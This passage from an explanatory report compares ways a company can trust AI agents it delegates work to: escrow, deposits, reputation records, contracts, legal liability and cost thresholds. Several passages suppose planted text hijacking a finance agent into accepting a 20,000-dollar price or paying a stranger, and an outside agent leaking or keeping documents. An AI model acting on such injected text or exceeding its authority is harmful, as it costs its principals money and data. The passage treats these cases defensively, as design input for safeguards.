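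The outside agent's deposit stays locked until every subcontract is final, and the facilitator rejects subcontracts that could finish too late. Sharma's example allows a day for disputes. If both contracts used his settings, the specialist's deadline would have to be more than a day before the company's. A job that had to be finished in an afternoon couldn't be subcontracted unless the parties shortened the time for disputes.

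The facilitator itself could keep all the money. PACT creates signed records that would help prove the theft, but the company would have to seek a remedy outside PACT.

### When checking costs more than the work

An evaluator that charges 1 dollar would add 5% to the price of the extraction job, but the same fee would be out of proportion to most payments between agents. Ramji and colleagues compare an example minimum evaluator fee of 1 dollar with the median payment in their data, which is 1 cent. The 1 dollar figure comes from a forum discussion of ERC-8183, a proposed standard for escrow with an outside evaluator, and not from a survey of prices. Even a minimum fee of 10 cents would be ten times the median payment.

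Checking only a few jobs saves money but requires a larger deposit. A buyer who spent an average of 1% of each job's one-cent price on checking could use the 1-dollar evaluator for only one job in 10,000. The chance of detection would then be 0.0001, and Sharma's rule would require a deposit of about 100 dollars for each one-cent job. One standing deposit could cover many jobs, but the checks would have to catch a cheat before its gains exceeded the deposit.

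Sharma divides contracts by the cost of checking the work as a share of the contract price. If that share is a small fraction of a percent, someone can check every delivery. At around 1%, sampling makes sense but may require the seller to post a deposit close to the price. Above roughly 10%, no deposit a seller would reasonably post makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for faults. The clerk's ten-row sample costs half the price of the extraction job, so the company has to arrange and pay for the check itself.

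Automated tests make checking affordable for small jobs. Sharma recommends the cheapest method that finds the failures the buyer cares about. For a one-cent currency conversion, a program can compare the answer with a published rate at almost no cost. No such program exists for a one-cent summary, so the buyer may have to accept the risk and stop buying if the work is poor.

### Who answers for a breach

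Escrow and deposits cover losses only up to the amount set aside. If the outside agent leaks the filings, the company may lose far more than $28.57. Fisher and McCormack (2026) write in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* that an agent "has no independent legal existence," so the company's claim is usually against the person or firm that uses the agent or provides it as a service.

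The United Nations commission on international trade law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law is a recommendation to states, so it has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code.

The parties can agree on how to attribute an agent's actions. If they don't, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The outside firm would therefore answer for a table its agent delivered, and couldn't avoid this just because the result was unexpected. Likewise, if the company's finance agent accepts a bad offer, the acceptance counts as the company's own.

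Suppose planted text leads the finance agent to accept a price of 20,000 dollars for the 40 filings. Under an optional provision, the outside firm couldn't rely on that acceptance if the company couldn't reasonably have expected it and the firm knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. The company could easily use the price to argue that the firm knew. It would have more trouble showing that it couldn't reasonably have expected the acceptance, because public warnings about prompt injection are common and a court might decide that the company should have expected such a mistake.

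The Model Law determines whose action it was but leaves the consequences to other law. It doesn't set damages or divide responsibility between the outside firm and the developer of its model. National law is still developing. Singapore's information and media authority, IMDA, convened more than 20 members of the legal community to discuss civil liability for agents, including whether accountability changes as agents become more autonomous.

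Companies can settle some of these questions in their own contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL on terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The May version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved.

### What a court can add and what it cannot undo

A court can interpret terms that software applies literally. In the earlier example, the table that mixed dollars and yen passed every agreed test. A judge could consider the company's messages, normal practice in financial extraction and what a reasonable firm would have understood. The company might win compensation, or it might lose because it never asked for a single currency. Fisher and McCormack point out that contract law relies on ideas such as reasonableness and good faith, which fixed code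 can't apply.

They also favour arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and suggest that arbitration bodies extend their existing procedures to agents. Fisher heads Integra Ledger and McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, so their organisations could gain business from this proposal. The paper gives no examples of arbitrators settling disputes between agents. Its claim that no framework connects agents' actions to the law is too strong, since UNCITRAL had already published rules for attributing those actions, though the rules depend on adoption by states.

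The warning about identity is still well founded. If a payment comes from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet, there may be no identifiable person or company to sue, whereas a conventional payment company usually checks who its customers are. Before the finance agent shares the folder, it should get the outside firm's legal name and agree with the firm on which law governs the contract and who will decide disputes.

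The company also needs evidence. If each agent keeps its own version of the terms, a court may have to decide which version is genuine. A contract signed by both sides, hashes of the filings and the table, and a signed verdict would make that decision easier. PACT produces most of these records. PACT limits what the facilitator can take from the outside agent, but it doesn't prevent the company from bringing a separate legal claim for a larger loss.

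Fisher and McCormack accept that safeguards should match the stakes and that a two-dollar request doesn't need the same arrangements as a five-million-euro contract. A lawsuit would rarely be worthwhile over a 20-dollar table but might be over a leak of the company's takeover plans. The company would still have to prove both the leak and the loss it caused.

Even a successful claim may come too late. Ciliberto and colleagues note that compensation cannot undo every harm. A court could order the outside firm to pay damages and delete the filings, but it couldn't confirm that nobody had kept another copy or make a competitor forget what it had read.

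## Choosing the basis of trust for a given task

Legal remedies can come too late, so the company has to decide what to rely on before it hands over any work. It can decide as follows:

1. Estimate the loss from a failure that nobody notices in time. This depends on what the company will do with the result, not on the price of the work.
2. Find the effects that nobody can undo, and have software limit them whoever the delegate is.
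3. Split the task until someone can check each part. Keep any part that nobody can check with a person, or give it to a delegate with a good record on similar work.
4. For each part, compare the expected cost of default trust, a record, a contract and doing the work in-house.
5. Use records to choose among the agents that accept the terms.
6. Repeat these steps when the delegate's model, its tools or the use of the result changes.

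### The features that decide

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics of a delegated task. Four of them largely settle the choice.

| Feature | In the running case | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability: how cheaply someone can check the result | Counting rows is almost free, but comparing a figure with its filing costs a dollar | Cheap checks favour a contract |
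| Reversibility: whether someone can undo the effects | The company can correct a figure but can't recall a leaked document | Irreversible effects need limits in advance |
| Criticality: how much harm a failure does | Little if the figures go into an archive, a lot if they guide a takeover | Default trust suits only low stakes |
| Subjectivity: how far success is a matter of taste | Low for the figures, high for a "useful" summary | Subjective work needs a record, feedback or a person |

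A fifth characteristic, contextuality, is how much sensitive background the delegate needs. Tasks that need none can go to less trusted agents, because those agents learn little they could leak.

For work that is hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues recommend a highly trusted delegate or expensive supervision. They also propose "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check.

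Suppose the company wants to know which of the 40 firms to buy. Nobody can verify the answer in an afternoon, but someone can check parts of the work. An outside agent can extract the revenue figures, and a clerk can compare them with the filings. A second agent, which never needs to see the filings, can convert the figures to dollars at a stated rate, and a program can repeat the calculation. A person should still decide which firm to buy.

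When a task is split, the company must also check that the parts fit together. In the earlier example with dollars and yen, every figure matched its filing but the ranking was wrong. Each new part also adds negotiation and checking. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable, low-stakes tasks should skip the whole process because the overhead would exceed their value. Their framework is a proposal without experiments, and they give no figure for the floor.

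### Six trust models and three bases

Hu and Rong divide trust between agents into six models, which fit the three bases fairly well.

| Model | What the delegator relies on | Basis | In the running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Implicit trust, if nobody checks it | A card that lists revenue extraction as a skill |
| Brief | A credential, usually signed by a third party | Reputation | An evaluator's signed test result |
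| Reputation | Ratings and past outcomes | Reputation | 8 good jobs and 2 bad ones |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence | Contract | Attestation that the promised model read the files |
| Stake | Money the agent loses if it breaks the terms | Contract | A deposit of 8.57 dollars |
| Constraint | Software limits on what the agent can do | Contract | A credential for one folder |

The fit isn't exact, because a client that accepts a brief may be trusting the brief's issuer by default, and a proof helps only if someone has specified what the agent must prove.

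Hu and Rong recommend proof and stake as the main conditions for high-impact actions, with briefs for identifying agents and reputation as an additional signal. Suppose planted text leads the finance agent to request a $20,000 payment to a stranger. The agent can still sign the request with its genuine key, and the hardware can still correctly attest that the approved software is running. Hu and Rong acknowledge that proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment.

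A stake doesn't stop the payment either. It gives the agent's operator a reason to guard against planted text, but a hijacked agent doesn't weigh the deposit when it acts. The company can claim the deposit only after the loss, which may be much larger, and an attacker may be willing to lose the deposit.

A payment service that accepts only approved accounts would block the request. So would requiring proof that the payee is on the approved list, because no valid proof would exist. Both depend on a rule about what the agent may do. The pipeline experiment by Safin and colleagues showed that such a rule can hold even when an attacker can forge signed tokens.

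Constraint should therefore come before proof and stake when an action is irreversible. Hu and Rong leave constraint out of their headline recommendation, but in their detailed guidelines they call hard constraints non-negotiable for agents built on language models. Their paper is a conceptual comparison with no experiments.

It is sound advice to let reputation affect an agent's ranking and the number of extra checks, but never to let it replace a basic safeguard. Twenty false ratings can cost about 5 cents, so a safeguard that a high score could switch off would be cheap to defeat.

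Hu and Rong also sort tasks into four tiers by potential harm:

- T0 covers reading public information and writing drafts. Claims and available credentials are enough, along with read-only access.
- T1 covers limited changes and small, reversible payments. It adds signed requests, narrow permissions and small refundable deposits.
- T2 covers actions with serious consequences. It requires proofs or approval by several validators, and stakes or insurance that match the worst loss.
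- T3 covers safety-critical work. It adds human supervision, redundant agents or multiple approvals, and limits that nobody can override.

If an agent attempts something above its current tier, the platform stops the action until it passes the stricter checks. The tiers give a quick estimate of how much protection a task needs, but they don't show whether that protection exists. Advice about a takeover, for example, has serious consequences, yet no agent can prove that the advice is right. The procedure therefore splits the task before it compares costs.

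### A comparison with invented figures

The figures in this comparison are invented to show how the choice works. Let $L$ be the loss from a failure that nobody detects in time, and suppose that an agent chosen without any evidence fails 10% of the time. Default trust then has an expected cost of

$$
0.10L
$$

Choosing by record lowers the failure rate to 4% if the record is genuine but raises it to 30% if it is fake. If $f$ is the chance that the chosen agent's record is fake, the expected cost is

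$$
\big(0.04(1-f)+0.30f\big)L=(0.04+0.26f)L
$$

This is below $0.10L$ only while $f$ is less than 0.06 / 0.26, or about 23%.

The value of $f$ for the chosen agent can be much higher than the share of fake records in the market. If 10% of records are fake and all the fakes have perfect scores, a finance agent that picks the highest score will usually pick a fake, much like the router in Prakash's simulation.

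A contract costs 12 dollars to write and 3 dollars to check. The check catches 80% of failures, and each one costs 5 dollars to redo. For the rest, limits in the contract reduce the loss to 15% of $L$. The expected cost is

$$
12+3+0.10\,(0.80\times 5+0.20\times 0.15L)=15.40+0.003L
$$

The contract is cheaper than default trust when $L$ is above 15.40 / 0.097, or about 159 dollars. If 100 tasks share one contract template, writing it costs 12 cents per task and the threshold falls to about 36 dollars.

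| Expected cost in dollars | $L$ = 20 | $L$ = 100 | $L$ = 200 | $L$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default trust | 2.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 100.00 |
| Record, 10% chance that it is fake | 1.32 | 6.60 | 13.20 | 66.00 |
| Record, 40% chance that it is fake | 2.88 | 14.40 | 28.80 | 144.00 |
| Contract for one task | 15.46 | 15.70 | 16.00 | 18.40 |
| Contract from a template for 100 tasks | 3.58 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 6.52 |

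A contract isn't worth its cost if the revenue figures are for an archive and an error would waste 20 dollars of somebody's time. If the same figures guide a takeover and an error would cost 1,000 dollars, a contract is the cheapest choice in the table, even for a single job. The contract also has to be cheaper than relying on a reasonably good record, not just cheaper than default trust. When the chance of a fake is 10%, this raises the error cost at which a contract becomes worthwhile to about 244 dollars for one task and 56 dollars with the template.

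### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the 159-dollar threshold for a single task.

| Assumption | Threshold if halved | Threshold if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of 10% | $313 | $81 |
| Writing cost of 12 dollars | $97 | $282 |
| Checking cost of 3 dollars | $143 | $190 |
| Cost of 5 dollars to redo a failure | $157 | $163 |
| Remaining loss of 15% of $L$ | $156 | $164 |

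The failure rate has the largest effect, but it is hard to know under default trust, because a company that never checks the work can't tell a 5% failure rate from a 20% one. Checking every result for a few weeks would give a better estimate.

The number of tasks that share a contract can matter even more, because it varies widely. Sharing a contract across ten tasks lowers the threshold from 159 dollars to 47, but sharing it across a hundred lowers it only to 36. With the template in use, checking becomes the main expense, and doubling its cost raises the threshold to 67 dollars, about as much as halving the failure rate does.

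Halving the share of failures that the check catches raises the threshold only to 167 dollars, because the limits on the remaining loss make up for the weaker check. Without those limits, the original check would give a threshold of 192.50 dollars. If the check catches nothing and the limits don't reduce the loss, the contract is never worth its cost, however large $L$ is.

With the filings, counting rows doesn't reveal that the outside agent has leaked a document, and a 20-dollar payment limit doesn't reduce the harm from the leak. The company should therefore make a separate comparison for each kind of failure. A contract that works well against wrong figures may be useless against leaks unless it also controls where the agent can send data.

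### Combining a record with a contract

A delegator can use records to choose an agent, a contract to limit what the agent does, and the results of completed contracts to update the records. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator sign a credential when it accepts the finished work. The credential lists the agent, the task, the date and the specification that the work met, so later clients can see what the agent did.

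With the invented figures, if $L$ is 1,000 dollars and the chance of a fake is 10%, adding a record to a strong contract lowers the expected cost only from 18.40 dollars to 17.24. The record is more useful when the contract is weak. If the check caught only 20% of failures and nothing limited the rest, choosing by record would lower the expected cost from about 95 dollars to 68. The company should therefore put most effort into records for the risks its terms can't control, such as an outside agent keeping a copy of what it reads.

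*Trust for resource control* (Shand, 2004) describes an early system that linked contracts and trust in this way. Its contracts are for computers that sell one another processor time. Each contract specifies what the seller must supply and includes a small program that calculates the price. The program's language has no loops, so each calculation finishes in a predictable time, and a computer can simulate the terms before accepting them.

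Each computer also keeps four totals for every partner: the value it expected to receive, the value it received, the cost it expected and the cost it paid. It uses these totals to adjust the partner's next offer:

$$
\text{expected return}=\frac{\dfrac{\text{value received}}{\text{value expected}}\times\text{value promised}}{\dfrac{\text{cost paid}}{\text{cost expected}}\times\text{cost quoted}}
$$

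Suppose the finance agent kept such totals. The outside agent has promised work worth 100 dollars and delivered work worth 80, for the agreed price of 60. It now offers work worth 40 dollars for 20. Because the outside agent has delivered 80 percent of the value it promised, the finance agent discounts the 40 to 32. The expected return is 1.6, and the finance agent accepts because this is above 1. If the offered work were worth only 24 dollars at the same price, the discounted value would be 19.20 dollars and the return 0.96, so the finance agent would decline.

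The totals also limit how much the finance agent can lose. It has received 20 dollars more in value than it has paid, so it may advance up to 20 dollars before more work arrives. If the difference falls to zero, it suspends the contract. Shand proves that a partner can never take more than this difference plus whatever it contributes during the contract, apart from a small amount it may use between measurements.

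This addresses the attack in which an agent does many small jobs honestly and then cheats on a large one. The attacker can steal the 20 dollars only because it has already delivered that much more than it received. But the proof uses the victim's valuation of the work, so the attacker still makes a profit if the earlier work was worth 80 dollars to the company but cost the attacker only 30.

The guarantee also depends on dividing the exchange into small steps. A server can stop supplying processor time after a second, but a folder leak or a 200-dollar payment happens in a single step.

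Shand tested the system in simulations. In one, a server had four clients. One paid in full, another paid half its bills, a third paid a shrinking share of each, and the last paid late. The server's profit was 165% with the trust model and 132% when it trusted everyone. In another test, a server that examined the price terms in advance earned 38%, compared with 26% for one that treated all contracts alike. Contract management took about 2% of processor time. These results support the design only modestly, because the trust test used unusually profitable contracts and Shand reported only one figure per condition for it, with no measure of spread.

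A new partner has no track record, so another participant may have to vouch for it. Shand and Bacon's *Policies in Accountable Contracts* describes a certificate in which a guarantor promises to pay a share of a partner's bad debts, such as 50%. Vouching for a thief is therefore more expensive than writing a false rating, which usually costs only a fee.

### How combinations fail

Relying on both an agent's track record and a contract is safest when one still works after the other fails. That protection disappears if good ratings lead to looser contract terms. Shand and Bacon suggest offering trusted participants better terms, and Tomašev and colleagues would let agents with high reputations work with minimal intervention. Both ideas reduce costs when the record is accurate, but if the record is false, a bad agent would get the work and the limits on it would be gone too.

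Suppose $L$ is 1,000 dollars and the company hires an agent that has a fake record and fails 30% of the time. The expected cost is 25.20 dollars with the full contract and 300 dollars if the company drops the contract because of the agent's high ratings.

The company can still reward a good record without this risk by giving a well-rated agent more work, a better price or faster payment after the check. It should keep the limits on access and total loss the same for every agent.

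Relaxed checking can also make the record misleading. Suppose an agent fails 10 jobs in every 100. A check that catches 80% of failures finds 8 of them, so the agent appears to succeed 92% of the time. Because the record is good, the company checks less and catches only 20% of failures. The agent now appears to succeed 98% of the time, although its work hasn't changed. The higher score seems to justify even less checking. To avoid this, the company can check a fixed share of every agent's work, chosen at random, and calculate the score from those jobs only.

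A completed contract also shows only that the agent met the contract's terms. The table that mixed dollars and yen passed every check, so the outside agent would receive a credential for successful work. Other clients might rely on that credential without knowing that the terms never mentioned currency. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering an agent's score when an error is discovered later, but this requires someone to find and report it.

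Success on one task may be weak evidence of success on a similar one. Holmström cites a field experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, improved management consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made their answers less accurate on another, even though the tasks looked similar to them. Newer models will fail on different tasks, but clients may still find it hard to predict which ones. Holmström therefore treats each increase in an agent's independence as a new authorisation decision that needs evidence from that work. By this standard, producing a hundred correct tables doesn't qualify the outside agent to convert currencies or make payments.

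Linking permissions to reputation can help an attacker shut down an honest agent, as with AgentCap's trust scores. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling an agent's credentials throughout the delegation chain if its reputation suddenly drops. But they also warn that a client may report false failures to damage a competitor, and such reports could stop the competitor's jobs in progress. A safer rule would pause new work after unverified complaints and cancel credentials only when there is evidence of misuse.

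### An internal summariser

Suppose an in-house agent summarises the company's meeting notes for staff. A poor summary wastes about 5 dollars of somebody's time, and the reader can go back to the notes. With the same invented failure rate, default trust is the better choice because it costs 50 cents per summary, while even the template contract costs about 3.54 dollars.

The agent should still have read-only access to the notes and no way to send them outside the company. The company sets these limits once, so they add almost no work to each summary. Because quality is partly a matter of taste, complaints from readers are more useful than a formal test.

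The right basis of trust changes if another agent starts acting on the summaries. If a summary leaves out a sentence about a cancelled order, that agent could pay for the order, and the loss would no longer be limited to 5 dollars. The right basis also changes if the summarising agent starts to work on documents from outside.

### A one-cent data purchase

The finance agent buys an exchange rate from an online service for one cent. If a bad answer wastes only that cent, default trust costs a tenth of a cent per purchase on average, so a contract is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. An outside evaluator with a minimum fee of 1 dollar is too expensive.

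A limit on total spending is still worthwhile, because a fault could make the agent buy the same rate thousands of times. The payment service can enforce a limit of, say, 5 dollars a day without examining each purchase. If the finance agent buys rates often, it can also rely on its own record of the service, which false clients can't alter.

However, the price of an exchange rate may be a poor guide to the loss a wrong one would cause. Suppose the company uses the rate to convert the yen figures in its takeover ranking, and a wrong rate would cost it 500 dollars. Default trust would then cost 50 dollars on average. The finance agent can buy the rate from a second service for another cent and, if the two rates differ by more than 1%, ask a person. The comparison would miss an error that both services had copied from the same source, so the finance agent should choose services that collect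 their data separately.

### An irreversible payment

Suppose the finance agent has to pay a supplier 20,000 dollars, and an email says that the supplier has a new bank account. At the invented 10% failure rate, default trust has an expected cost of 2,000 dollars. A contract has an expected cost of 415.40 dollars. The contract formula would give 75.40 dollars if limits reduced an undetected loss to 15% of the full amount, but they can't here because nobody can recall this payment.

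A better check before payment is worth far more than its price. If having a person phone the supplier on a known number costs 30 dollars instead of 3 but catches 99% of failures, the expected cost falls to about 62.50 dollars. A deposit from the supplier would add little, because it would not deter a thief who had sent the email, since the supplier would be the one to lose it.

The company can also separate reversible work from the irreversible step. The finance agent may compare the invoice with the order and draft the payment, since someone can correct a draft. The payment service should release money only to approved accounts, and only a person should be able to approve a new one. If the supplier agrees to escrow, the company has time to check the goods before the payment becomes final.

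A signed AP2 mandate could show what the company authorised. However, Tomašev and colleagues found early in 2026 that AP2 had no escrow, no milestone payments and no built-in way to recover money, so the company would need a separate service for these.

The supplier's record is a good reason to buy from it again, but even ten years of reliable deliveries don't show that the new account belongs to the supplier.

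The company shouldn't respond by asking a person to approve every payment. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without real checks. Software can release payments that match an order and go to an approved account, so the person has time to phone about the new ones.
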